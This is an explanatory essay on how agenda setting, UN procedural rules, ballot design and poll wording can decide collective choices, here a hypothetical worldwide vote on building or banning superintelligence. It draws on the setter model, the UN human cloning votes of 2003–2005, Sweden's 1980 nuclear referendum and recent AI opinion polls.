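So far every option has reached the ballot at some point. But in international agreements, a small group often writes a text that everybody else can only accept or reject. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal introduced the standard model of this situation, now called the setter model, in *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo* (1978). One person or body, the setter, makes a single proposal. It passes if a majority votes for it. Otherwise, a fallback that everyone knows in advance takes effect.

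The setter's power depends heavily on that fallback. In the first example:

| If the proposal fails, the result is | Proposals that would pass |
|---|---|
| Build | Conditional 72–28, Delay 72–28, Never 52–48 |
| Never | Conditional 65–35, Delay 65–35 |
| Delay | Conditional 52–48 |
| Conditional | None |

If building continues when voters fail to agree, the setter can pass any of the other three options. A setter who wants a permanent ban can get one, although 65 of the 100 voters would prefer either a conditional ban or a delay. The voters can choose only between the permanent ban and building now, so the 17 who rank Conditional first would vote for the permanent ban.

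This is probably the most realistic row, since companies would carry on if there were no agreement, as they would after a tie. A dangerous fallback helps to pass some restriction, which people who fear the technology might expect to work in their favour, but it also gives whoever drafts the restriction more freedom to choose which one.

A safer fallback takes that freedom away. If development stopped for a fixed period whenever the vote failed, only Conditional could pass. Oregon made a similar change to its votes on school budgets. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's proposed tax levy, spending could fall to a very low level or even zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win approval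 for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

An interim halt would be much harder to arrange for superintelligence than for school budgets, because countries would have to agree to the halt before voting on anything else. If that earlier vote failed, the fallback would again be Build.

The setter can also have too little power to get their first choice. In the second example with Build as the fallback, Conditional fails by 33 to 67, and so does Delay. Only Never passes, by 65 to 35. A setter who shares the ranking of the 33 wants Conditional most, but has to either propose a permanent ban or let building continue.

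Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, warns that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Among other things, it assumes that only the setter can make proposals. If a second country could put Conditional on the ballot in the first example, Conditional would beat Never, the setter's preferred option, in a pairwise vote. The model is therefore most useful for the final stage of a negotiation, when the text is fixed and delegates can only vote yes or no.

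### Does it work on real people, and on people who see it coming?

Charles Plott and Michael Levine's *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes an early practical case from a large amateur flying club to which they both belonged. The club had to choose the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet. Preliminary meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. The club was going to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

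This problem led them to study agendas experimentally. They concluded that "within a range of circumstances" it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they did not yet know how wide the range was or exactly which principles explained the influence. The members were choosing a fleet of aircraft with many separate features, and they had little chance to work out how an early vote would affect a later one. Governments voting on four options would have advisers to work this out.

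If experienced voters can all see that a vote for Build now leads to Never later, they can take this into account. Earlier theory suggests that this protects them to some extent, because voters who look ahead narrow the range of results the chair can reach when the chair must fix the whole order in advance.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that the protection can disappear if the chair doesn't fix the order in advance. The model starts with a fallback and has a known, finite number of rounds. In each round, one proposer suggests an alternative to the current fallback, and the majority's choice becomes the fallback for the next round. The choice in the last round takes effect. Voters correctly predict what will follow from each result. The proposer can react to each vote but can't make binding promises about later proposals.

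In the theorem, a situation is manipulable if, for every option except the proposer's favourite, there is another option that both the proposer and a majority strictly prefer to it. With enough rounds, the proposer gets their favourite in every equilibrium, whatever the initial fallback, if and only if the situation is manipulable.

The second example shows how this works. Suppose that Build is the initial fallback, there are two rounds, and the proposer has no vote but shares the ranking of the 33: Conditional, Delay, Never, Build. With a single round, this proposer could get nothing better than Never. Now consider the last of the two rounds:

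- If Build is still the fallback, the proposer will suggest Never, which wins 65 to 35.
- If Never has become the fallback, the proposer will suggest Conditional, which wins 68 to 32.

In the first round, the proposer suggests Never. Every voter can see that accepting it leads to Conditional and rejecting it leads to Never, so they are choosing between those two outcomes. The 35 who want to build now therefore vote to replace Build with Never, and the 32 who want a permanent ban vote against the change. Never passes 68 to 32, and the final result is Conditional, without any voter having made a mistake.

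The same method works for the other two groups. A proposer who shares the ranking of the 35 can always reach Build within two rounds, and one who shares the ranking of the 32 can always reach Never. A proposer who ranks Delay first, then Never, Build and Conditional, can even reach Delay within three rounds, although every voter prefers Conditional to Delay.

The first example is safer because no majority prefers any other option to Conditional. Whenever Conditional is the fallback, no proposer can replace it. But if the fallback is Build, a proposer who wants Never can still avoid proposing Conditional, pass Never, and then make no further proposals.

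A majority winner no longer protects against manipulation once side deals are allowed. Ali and colleagues prove that if the proposer can transfer benefits from some voters to others, every situation is manipulable under any voting rule that gives no individual a veto. Under simple majority rule, three rounds are enough. Negotiators could easily attach money, chips or access to AI services to an agreement on superintelligence, and rich countries would probably have to offer such benefits to get one. In the model, the proposer doesn't end up paying anyone, because the possibility of shifting benefits is enough to break up each opposing majority.

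Three of the theorem's assumptions matter a lot for a worldwide vote: a single proposer makes every proposal, voters know enough about one another to predict every later vote, and there is a last round. The second is optimistic for nearly 200 governments. The third matters because, in versions other researchers have studied where voting can continue indefinitely, the possibility of reconsideration severely limits the proposer. So a proposer benefits from a deadline and, as Ali and colleagues note, has a reason to invent excuses for one. The pace of the technology may justify announcing that the world must decide on superintelligence by a particular date, but the announcement also strengthens whoever controls the drafting.

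### The United Nations' rules on what comes first

A worldwide vote would need rules of order, and the United Nations General Assembly already has some. Its *Rules of Procedure* give each member state one vote and don't count abstentions towards the majority. Two of the rules settle most questions about the order of the votes.

Rule 91 covers rival proposals on the same question. The Assembly votes on them in the order members submitted them, unless it decides otherwise, and after each vote it may decide whether to vote on the next. This resembles the successive procedure, with two differences. Voting can continue after a proposal passes, so the Assembly could in principle adopt two conflicting texts. The last proposal must also pass a vote rather than win by default, so if every proposal fails, the Assembly adopts no resolution and things continue as before.

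Submitting a proposal early can help or hurt it, depending on how delegates vote. Suppose, in the first example with 100 states, that building continues unless the Assembly agrees on something, and that the proposals arrive in the order Never, Delay, Conditional. If delegates vote for anything they prefer to no agreement, the Never proposal passes at once by 52 to 48, and the Assembly can decline to vote on the rest. If they vote only for their favourite among the possibilities that remain, there are 35 votes for Never, then 20 for Delay, then 72 for Conditional, which passes. If the proposals arrive in the reverse order, Conditional passes at once in the first case, and the Never proposal passes at the end in the second.

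A mistake would be hard to undo, because under Rule 81 the Assembly can reconsider an adopted or rejected proposal during the same session only if two thirds of those voting agree. In the first example, if Never passed after Conditional had failed, the 65 who prefer Conditional would be two votes short of reopening the question.

Rule 90, which covers amendments, resembles the amendment procedure. The Assembly votes first on whether to change the text, then on the resulting text. An amendment can therefore defeat a proposal that would otherwise pass. In the second example, a permanent ban would beat continued building by 65 to 35. But if somebody moves to add the words "until the conditions are met", the amendment passes 68 to 32, and the amended proposal then loses to continued building, 33 to 67. The 35 who want to build now get this result just by voting for what they prefer.

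If there are several amendments, the Assembly votes first on the one "furthest removed in substance from the original proposal", much like the parliamentary custom of taking extremes first. If adopting that amendment necessarily implies rejecting another, the other never comes to a vote. Suppose the original proposal is a permanent ban, and one amendment would change it to a five-year delay and another to a conditional ban. In the first example, either amendment would beat the original by 65 to 35. So if delegates compare each amendment only with the original, the first one voted on wins and the other never gets a vote. Delegates could honestly disagree about which amendment is further from a permanent ban, because that depends on how long the conditions would take to meet.

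In November 2026, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These figures come from a UN press release, as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026); Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions. The draft concerns non-military uses of AI in development and doesn't propose to prohibit superintelligence. It goes to the full Assembly in December.

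Much of the argument was about order. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had held substantive discussions. Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. The votes don't show how states would have ranked this draft against a different text, or against no resolution until the other process had finished.

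The outcome also depends on the required majority. The 79 votes in favour were 58% of the yes and no votes, which was enough. The full Assembly requires two thirds for "important questions", which include recommendations on maintaining international peace and security. A resolution to prohibit superintelligence might well count as one. A two-thirds rule would change the result of the earlier calculation, because Never would fail with 52 votes and Delay, voted on next, would pass with 72.

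The Assembly can also avoid choosing. Any representative may move to adjourn the debate on an item, and after at most four speeches the Assembly votes on that motion before any proposal. Supporters of waiting can therefore get their vote first, whatever order the proposals were submitted in. In the first example, 65 of the 100 voters would prefer Delay if they expected the debate to end in Never, but only 48 would if they expected Conditional. But adjournment is a poor substitute for Delay, because it does not stop anyone from building in the meantime. States have used such a motion when faced with rival proposals to ban human cloning.

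## What happened when the United Nations chose between banning human cloning and waiting?

On 6 November 2003, the General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, was considering two rival plans for a treaty on human cloning. One would have led to a ban on all human cloning and the other to a ban on only some forms of it. The delegates voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to adjourn the debate for two years, so neither plan came to a vote.

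Governments disagreed about how much to ban. Reproductive cloning aims to produce a child who is a genetic copy of someone else. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists create a cloned embryo and destroy it to obtain stem cells, which might help treat serious diseases. France and Germany had brought the subject to the UN in 2001 and proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning only. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning, the United Nations, and Beyond* (2003), they kept it narrow because they did not think a ban that included research cloning could succeed. Many other governments thought a narrow ban was worse than no ban.

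### A total ban, a partial ban or two more years

Costa Rica led the campaign for a total ban. Its draft resolution would have told a UN committee to write a treaty against all human cloning and encouraged states to prohibit research on it at home in the meantime. The United States, Italy, Spain and Nigeria were among the sponsors.

In its draft, Belgium proposed a treaty that would ban reproductive cloning everywhere. States would also have to control research cloning, but each could choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate it within its own borders. The United Kingdom, China and Japan were among the draft's sponsors. Neither draft would have banned anything by itself, because each would only have started negotiations on a treaty.

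Iran, on behalf of the 57 states of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, then moved to adjourn the debate until the Assembly's 2005 session. Under UN rules, such a motion is voted on before any proposal. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 23rd meeting* (2003) gives the arguments. Iran said the motion took no side between the drafts and would allow time to reach a consensus. Belgium supported it on behalf of all the sponsors of the partial ban, arguing that a global treaty needed general agreement. India agreed. Uganda, which belonged to the Islamic Conference but had sponsored the total ban, spoke against the motion, as did Spain.

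Spain also objected that the rules allowed delegates to adjourn a debate but not to move an item to a particular later session, so it considered Iran's motion a proposal. A proposal would have been taken in turn, probably after a vote on the Costa Rican draft. The chair put Iran's motion to the vote anyway.

### Who voted to wait?

The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists the original sponsors of both drafts, and a summary by the United Nations (2004) names those who joined later. Comparing these lists with the roll call, and with the absent states named in a United Nations press release, gives the following:

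| States | For waiting | Against | Abstained | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 sponsors of the total ban | 0 | 62 | 0 | 4 |
| 23 sponsors of the partial ban | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 102 other states | 57 | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| All 191 members | 80 | 79 | 15 | 17 |

Every sponsor of the partial ban voted to postpone it, and no sponsor of the total ban did. Benin, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire and Turkmenistan had sponsored the total ban but missed the vote. If any two of them had voted against postponement, the motion would have failed by 80 to 81.

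The sponsors of a ban may have had two reasons for voting to put it off. Belgium said that a divided vote would produce a treaty many countries ignored. Its allies could also see that the rival draft had almost three times as many sponsors as theirs, and may have feared it would pass. Two weeks earlier, according to a United Nations press release, the British delegate had said that the United Kingdom would not join any treaty that aimed to ban therapeutic cloning worldwide. Waiting was therefore probably a real second choice for the British, behind a partial ban and ahead of a total one. We can't tell from the roll call whether other states voted strategically, against their real rankings.

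However, the sponsors of the partial ban supplied fewer than a third of the 80 votes to wait. Most came from states that had sponsored no proposal, and their reasons varied. A country's own law was a poor guide to its vote. Germany had prohibited all forms of cloning since 1991, and both Germany and France wanted the widest possible ban. But they voted to wait, calling postponement "the lesser evil" compared with a vote that would split the committee. Canada said it had also legislated against all forms of cloning, but it abstained.

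Nigeria's delegate noted that the committee had postponed the question for one year the year before and had now postponed it for two, so perhaps in 2005 it would choose four.

### From a treaty to a declaration

The decision to wait two years stood for less than five weeks. It was only a committee's recommendation to the full General Assembly, and Costa Rica lobbied the Assembly to vote on the total ban instead. Times Higher Education's *Total ban on human cloning finds its way back onto UN agenda* (2003) reported speculation that some of the 15 abstaining states had come round to a total ban. But Costa Rica realised it didn't have enough votes, according to CBS News' *U.N. Puts Cloning Talks On Hold*, and settled for a shorter delay. On 9 December the Assembly agreed, without a vote, to take up the question again the following year.

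In October 2004 the same two camps returned with similar drafts. In the debate, summarised by the United Nations (2004), the United Kingdom hardened its position, saying it would neither help negotiate nor sign a treaty banning all human cloning. Singapore blamed the deadlock on a group of states with an "all-or-nothing attitude". As a concession, China dropped its objection to including rules on therapeutic cloning in a treaty against reproductive cloning. The Islamic Conference asked both sides not to force a vote.

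The committee did not choose between the two treaty drafts. On 19 November Italy, which had sponsored the total ban in 2003, introduced a text for a non-binding declaration to replace both. Italy suggested it once it became clear that neither side had the votes to win, according to BioEd Online's *UN ditches cloning ban*. The committee agreed only to use the text as the starting point for talks in February. The Belgian diplomat Marc Pecsteen told the Sun Journal, "It's not that there's consensus on the Italian text."

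The talks failed to produce a consensus, and on 18 February 2005 the committee finally voted on substance. By then there was also a revised text, which Honduras had proposed and the United States backed, according to The Register's *UN committee backs human cloning ban* (2005). The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) records five votes that afternoon:

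| Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the revised text before the Italian one | 69 | 39 | 39 |
| Add a reference to reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity | 59 | 47 | 41 |
| Delete the first operative paragraph | 48 | 57 | 42 |
| Narrow the call for a ban | 52 | 55 | 42 |
| Approve the declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |

The first vote changed the order, and none of the five was on the Italian text itself. Belgium proposed the three amendments.

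The UN came closest to choosing directly between the two original positions when it voted on narrowing the ban. The revised text called on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Belgium's proposal would have called on them to prohibit reproductive cloning unconditionally, and other forms only so far as they are incompatible with human dignity. The proposal lost by three votes, so two states changing sides would have reversed the result.

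States read the revised text differently, so even this was not a clean comparison between a total and a partial ban. The United Kingdom and China voted against it because people could read it as a call to ban therapeutic cloning. Russia voted for it but hoped states would still allow therapeutic cloning. Norway banned both kinds of cloning at home and had sponsored the total ban, but voted against the declaration because it saw no merit in a non-binding one.

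The full Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Seven more delegations later told the UN that they had meant to vote in favour, but even 91 votes would have been less than half of the 191 members. The United Kingdom and Japan had said in February that the declaration would not stop their research. After more than three years, the UN had no treaty even against reproductive cloning, which practically every government wanted to ban.

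### Was there a majority winner?

The 2005 roll call sheds some light on what the 2003 vote meant:

| Vote on waiting, 2003 | For the declaration, 2005 | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 for | 19 | 29 | 22 | 10 |
| 79 against | 58 | 2 | 5 | 14 |

In the 2005 vote on the declaration, the states that had voted to wait split three ways, while most of those that had opposed waiting stayed together. France and Germany had acted jointly in 2003 and given the same explanation, but Germany now voted for the declaration and France against it. The majority for waiting evidently combined states that wanted different things, and such a majority can form part of a voting cycle.

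But no state ever submitted a ranking of the total ban, the partial ban and waiting. To see how much this matters, suppose that the 159 states that voted yes or no in 2003 were all comparing waiting with a total ban, and that they fell into three blocs. Each row below is an imaginary set of rankings, from best to worst:

| Result | 79 against waiting | 40 for waiting | Other 40 for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
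| Majority circle | Total, Partial, Wait | Partial, Wait, Total | Wait, Total, Partial |
| Partial ban wins | Total, Partial, Wait | Partial, Wait, Total | Wait, Partial, Total |
| Waiting wins | Total, Wait, Partial | Partial, Wait, Total | Wait, Total, Partial |

All three rows fit the sponsor lists, and in all three waiting beats a total ban by 80 to 79. In the top row, the total ban beats the partial ban and the partial ban beats waiting, each by 119 to 40, so the majorities form a cycle. If the last bloc swaps its second and third choices, the partial ban beats the total ban by 80 to 79 and becomes the majority winner. If the 79 instead prefer waiting to a partial ban, waiting beats both of the others.

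It is unclear from the speeches which row is closest. According to the UN's summary of the debate, some supporters of a total ban wanted to proceed with whichever draft would produce a treaty soonest, even the Belgian one, which fits the upper two rows. Others called a partial ban a "false ban" that would turn embryos into commodities, which fits the bottom row better. Monaco said it favoured a total ban but could accept a partial one to close loopholes, and then voted to wait. Austria was ready to start negotiating either ban at once, and voted against waiting.

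Neither side reportedly had enough votes, which suggests that the bottom row applies. If neither draft could win a majority against having no treaty for the time being, waiting was the majority winner. This evidence is fairly weak, because it rests on diplomats' private head counts and because some delegates would have opposed any draft that lacked a consensus, whatever they thought of its content.

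For the same reason, a majority may have preferred even the total ban to waiting, although waiting won. Germany voted to wait to avoid a divisive vote, so it may still have preferred a total ban to no treaty. Enough of the 80 countries that voted to wait may have felt the same way to form that majority.

The record shows that a procedural motion decided which options the committee compared. The motion passed by 80 to 79. If one delegate had switched sides, it would have failed and the delegates would have gone on to consider the drafts, unless somebody had found another way to stop them, but nobody knows what they would have chosen.

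### How superintelligence differs

No government at the UN defended cloning babies. Indonesia's delegate said all states wished to ban it, according to the UN record of the October 2004 debate. So no option in the debate over reproductive cloning corresponded to Build, and the states were arguing over how to restrict something they all rejected. Few states, if any, were racing to clone babies. The danger delegates described came from individual scientists who had announced that they would try. Superintelligence, by contrast, has powerful supporters, and the US president describes AI as a race his country must win.

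Research cloning is a closer parallel, because some governments did want it. South Korea spoke of its potential for hundreds of millions of patients, and the United Kingdom planned to carry on whatever the UN decided. Belgium warned that Costa Rica's approach would produce a treaty without the countries whose scientific ability made their participation crucial, and called that outcome a "symbolic victory". The same problem would be worse for a ban on superintelligence, because a few countries could build it and people everywhere could suffer if it went badly wrong in one of them.

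Waiting also carried relatively little risk in 2003. Many countries already had their own laws against reproductive cloning, and the likely harm from two more years without a treaty was that someone might clone a child. Supporters of a partial ban could accept that risk to avoid a treaty they disliked. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone would find it much harder to vote for an adjournment while companies kept building, and might instead accept a ban they thought too broad or too narrow. But an adjournment would attract people who want to build superintelligence now, because they could carry on in the meantime. Hardly anyone had a comparable reason to vote for adjournment in 2003.

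## Can the wording and the list of options decide the outcome?

Someone has to write the list of options before a vote. In the cloning debate, the sponsors of the two drafts wrote it, and in an opinion poll, the polling firm or its client does. Whoever writes the list can merge two options, split one, leave one out, or reword one. Any of these changes can alter the result even if every voter's opinion of the policies stays the same.

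### Merging, splitting and leaving out

Suppose the 100 voters of the first example each mark one favourite, honestly, and the option with the most votes wins. The result depends heavily on the ballot paper:

| Ballot | First choices | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| All four options | Never 35, Build 28, Delay 20, Conditional 17 | Never |
| Never split into a broad and a narrow ban | Build 28, Delay 20, broad ban 18, narrow ban 17, Conditional 17 | Build |
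| Delay left out | Conditional 37, Never 35, Build 28 | Conditional |
| Conditional left out | Delay 37, Never 35, Build 28 | Delay |
| Build left out | Delay 48, Never 35, Conditional 17 | Delay |
| Delay and Conditional merged into "Not yet" | Not yet 37, Never 35, Build 28 | Not yet |

Each of the four options wins on at least one of these ballots.

The split in the second row could easily happen. Some supporters of a permanent ban want it to cover AI that matches people, as the Sanders and Casar bill does, while others would ban only AI that outperforms people. If the ballot lists both bans, their supporters divide 18 to 17 and Build wins with 28 votes, even though it would lose a pairwise vote against any other option, including either ban. This is the spoiler problem again, except that the two options taking votes from each other are almost the same.

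Merging has a different drawback. "Not yet" wins with 37 votes, but it isn't a policy until somebody decides whether the wait ends on a date or when certain conditions hold. In a second vote on this, Conditional would win 52 to 48. Without a second vote, the officials who carry out the decision would make the choice themselves.

In the first example, removing or splitting a losing option doesn't change the result under pairwise majority voting. Conditional still beats both versions of the ban by 65 to 35 and beats every other option on the list, so it can lose only if the author of the list leaves it out.

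Voting theorists call two options clones if no voter ranks anything else between them. Clones hurt each other under plurality voting, but they can help each other under the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. With the original four options, Conditional wins the first example by 289 points to 285 for Delay. The result changes if the list gains a second version of Delay that every voter ranks just below the first, perhaps because it is the same wait with more paperwork. If first place is still worth four points, last place is now worth zero. The original Delay keeps its 285 points because the new version is always below it. Conditional drops to 241 because 48 voters now rank two versions of Delay above it instead of one. Delay therefore wins because of an added option that no voter ranks first.

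Supporters of Conditional could respond by adding a slightly worse copy of their own option, which would put Conditional eight points ahead again. Each side benefits from proposing many near-copies of its favourite under the Borda count, whereas under plurality voting it benefits from persuading the other side to do so.

### Sweden's three ways to give up nuclear power

Sweden held an advisory referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. The ballot offered three "lines":

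| Line | Main content | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use at most twelve reactors, then phase them out as jobs and welfare allow | 18.9% |
| 2 | The same, with energy saving and public ownership of nuclear plants | 39.1% |
| 3 | No further expansion; close the six running reactors within ten years | 38.7% |
| Blank | | 3.3% |

Lines 1 and 2 had the same main text about reactors. Together they got 58% of the votes, a majority for using all twelve reactors that Sweden had running, finished or under construction. But the ballot split this majority between two options, so Line 2 finished only 0.4 percentage points ahead of Line 3. If a few voters in every thousand had switched from Line 2 to Line 3, the fastest phase-out would have come first even though most voters had chosen a slower one.

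None of the lines would have expanded nuclear power beyond the twelve reactors or kept it permanently. So a campaigner could truthfully say that almost 97% of voters had backed a phase-out, even though voters could reject one only by casting a blank vote or staying at home. The Moderate Party, which favored nuclear power, campaigned for Line 1.

The wording mattered as well. Lines 1 and 2 used the phrase "phase out", which sounds like a reduction, but they allowed the number of running reactors to double, and it had doubled by 1985. After the referendum, parliament decided that the last reactor should close by 2010, but in 2010 it voted to let new reactors replace old ones.

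A ballot on superintelligence could have each of these features. If it listed only Delay, Conditional and Never, Delay would win the first example with 48 votes, including 28 from people who want to build now. An option called "phased restriction" could let companies finish training any system they had already started, and many voters might not notice.

### One poll, several headlines

The Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 and published a poll of 2,000 US adults the same month. The firm Bryson Gillette conducted the poll from 29 September to 5 October. According to its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that "superhuman AI" refers to systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

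Asked how such AI should be developed, people answered as follows:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| A middle answer, which the firm labels "ambiguous" | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |
| None of these | 4% |

The 34%, 11% and 4% come from subtracting published figures, so rounding could make each of them slightly wrong.

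The best-known result comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which reports that 64% think developers should either wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe and controllable or never build it. This figure combines the top two rows, which is fair if the question is whether companies should go ahead today, because both groups oppose that.

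But the same table would support other headlines:

| Possible headline | Sum |
|---|---|
| Two thirds of Americans stop short of a permanent ban on superhuman AI | 34 + 16 + 11 + 5 = 66% |
| Half of Americans take a middle position on superhuman AI | 34 + 16 = 50% |
| Only three in ten Americans would ban superhuman AI for good | 30% |
| No plan for superhuman AI has majority support | 34% at most |

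The 34% who want safety confirmed first make up more than half of the 64% who wouldn't build now, and also more than half of the 66% who stop short of a permanent ban, so a headline writer can count them on either side. One passage by the Future of Life Institute makes this harder to see by putting the 64% figure directly after the conditional answer and mentioning a permanent ban only afterwards. A hurried reader could conclude that 64% support Conditional, nearly twice the real share.

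Even the order of the two most popular answers is rather uncertain. Conditional leads Never by four points, and the sampling error on that gap is about three and a half points. The poll also recorded only one answer per person, so it doesn't show how many supporters of Never would accept Conditional, or what supporters of Conditional would choose if it weren't an option.

Another part of the poll asked people whether they supported each of several approaches. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support, and an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe had 64%. These add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both, although strictly speaking developers can't go slowly and stop at the same time. Among people working in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in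 that group too.

People may answer like this because they support anything that seems better than what is happening now, or because they read "unrestricted" more narrowly than the pollster intended. Still, asking about each policy separately can produce majorities for several incompatible policies, and advocates can then quote whichever result supports their position.

### A ban and a pause in one question

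On 9 September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress released a poll on the Sanders and Casar bill. The firm had asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

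People were judging two policies at once, so this result may not mean strong support for Never. Suppose that 30 of 100 voters want both the pause and the ban, and another 38 want only the pause but would accept the ban to get it. The bill then has 68 supporters, although a separate vote on the ban would fail with 30. If the 38 instead wanted only the ban but would accept the pause, the pause would be the unpopular part, and the poll result would be the same.

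The bill's pause and permanent ban are easy to separate in principle. Sanders had already been demanding a pause when he added the ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The poll from the previous year is weak evidence that the pause is more popular. 30% chose Never, and another 34% would allow superhuman AI only once it was safe. Together they make up 64%, close to the 68% who supported the bill. However, the polls were almost a year apart and surveyed different populations, and opinion may have moved towards a ban in the meantime.

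Bundling can also defeat two popular proposals. Suppose 60 of 100 voters want the pause and 60 want the ban, but only 20 want both. If the other 80 vote against any bill containing a part they dislike, the combined bill gets 20 votes.

Nine days after the Data for Progress poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The bill would stop advanced AI development, at least temporarily, so the two polls seem to disagree.

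The two findings may not conflict. The CBS finding is about AI development in general, and a person can want medical AI to keep improving while wanting superintelligence banned. The options also differed. Someone who most wants slower development would pick "slow" over "stop", but could also support the bill as an improvement on the present pace. This is the situation in the setter model, where voters can only accept a proposal or keep the fallback. Someone who supports the bill prefers it to whatever they think would happen otherwise, and people probably had different ideas about what that was.

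### Different words for the same thing

Most polls don't ask about the four options. A common question is whether AI is moving too fast, and the share who say it is has been fairly stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives 63% for "too quickly" in February 2026, with 19% for "about the right pace", 2% for "too slowly" and 16% not sure. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* for the Associated Press, report that by the autumn 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Almost no one is counted as not sure in the autumn figures, which may be why the two smaller groups look bigger.

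We can't tell from these answers which of the four options people want. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast could rank Delay, Conditional or Never first, or might be content with Build if companies took a little more care.

Asking what should happen, rather than what is happening, can make a larger difference. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents to one US survey thought AI development was too fast, while 72% in another preferred to slow it down. The samples also differed, but someone who thinks the current pace is fine could still choose "slow down" over "speed up" if those were the main choices. When the second pollster gave people more detail, support for slowing down stayed at 72%, but support for speeding up rose from 8% to 15%. The extra detail seems to have persuaded people who had not taken a side.

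How a poll describes the technology affects support for a permanent ban much more than support for requiring proof of safety first. Bryson Gillette asked the same 2,000 people about superhuman AI and about "expert-level AI", which performs "as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks". Only 17% said nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, compared with 30% for superhuman AI. The share who wanted the technology proven safe and controllable first was 40% for expert-level AI and 34% for superhuman AI.

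Common Dreams describes the systems the bill would ban as able to surpass human cognition and resist being shut down. But under Sanders and Casar's definition, the ability to disempower humanity is one of two separate grounds for a ban, so an obedient system that only matched human experts could also be banned. For such a system, the 17% may be a better guide to support for Never than the 30%, because people asked about "superintelligence" probably imagine something much more powerful and dangerous.

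A good ballot would define the technology, but no definition is entirely neutral. The definition in the Bryson Gillette poll included the claim that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. This claim is relevant, but including it probably makes people more cautious, and leaving it out would have pushed them the other way. Before the vote, organisers could at least give different descriptions to randomly chosen groups and publish how much the answers differed.

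### Who chose these four options?

The list of Build, Delay, Conditional and Never also leaves out some popular policies. One is "slow, heavily regulated" development, which 73% supported in the Bryson Gillette poll and which permits more than Conditional but less than Build. Leaving it out could matter a great deal, since in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* the same ban beats having no regulation but loses heavily to required safety standards.

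Other people have divided up the subject differently. The blog dw2 (2024), in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, sets out four choices, which differ mainly in how many organisations in the world may develop superintelligence:

- Many organisations may, but campaigners urge them to be much more careful.
- Only one may, so that there is no race.
- None may take specific steps towards superintelligence until it is clear how to make it safe.
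- None may make any major improvement to AI until it is clear that this won't lead to superintelligence.

This list has no permanent ban and no delay of fixed length, so the 35 voters in the first example who want Never would have to settle for one of the two pauses. But it does distinguish between many developers and one, which the single word "Build" does not. That distinction matters most to the 32 voters in the second example who fear a monopoly. They might rank the option with many developers above both pauses and the option with one developer last.

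The blog's own proposal isn't exactly on its list. It would start with the third choice and later switch to the fourth if the science of predicting AI capabilities went badly, or to the second if it went well. Many sensible policies also specify what to do as people learn more, and a short list rarely has room for them.

A longer list of options is not obviously better. An informal poll on one online forum offered 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building even human-level AI. Several would allow development to continue unless something happened, such as a major disaster or unemployment above 20%. Under Conditional, by contrast, nobody may build until something happens. The organiser doubted that any ordering of the positions would make sense to everyone, and suggested that people average their views to find a place on the scale.

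The poll shows how much depends on how the answers are grouped afterwards, though with only 39 voters it can't measure public opinion. Five people chose never building, ten a pause now, eight a pause if some trigger occurred, and twelve other forms of regulation. Two were neutral and two favoured acceleration. So 23 of the 39 wanted AI stopped or paused, either now or after a trigger, and 24 of the 39 did not want it stopped or paused now. Both groups are majorities because the eight who would wait for a trigger are counted in each.

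If the group first votes on which list to use, people who can predict the result of each list will vote for the one that leads to the result they want. In the first example under plurality voting, Never wins with the full list, Conditional wins if Delay is left out, and Delay wins if Conditional is left out. A majority prefers Conditional to either Never or Delay, so a majority would also prefer the list without Delay to either of the other lists.

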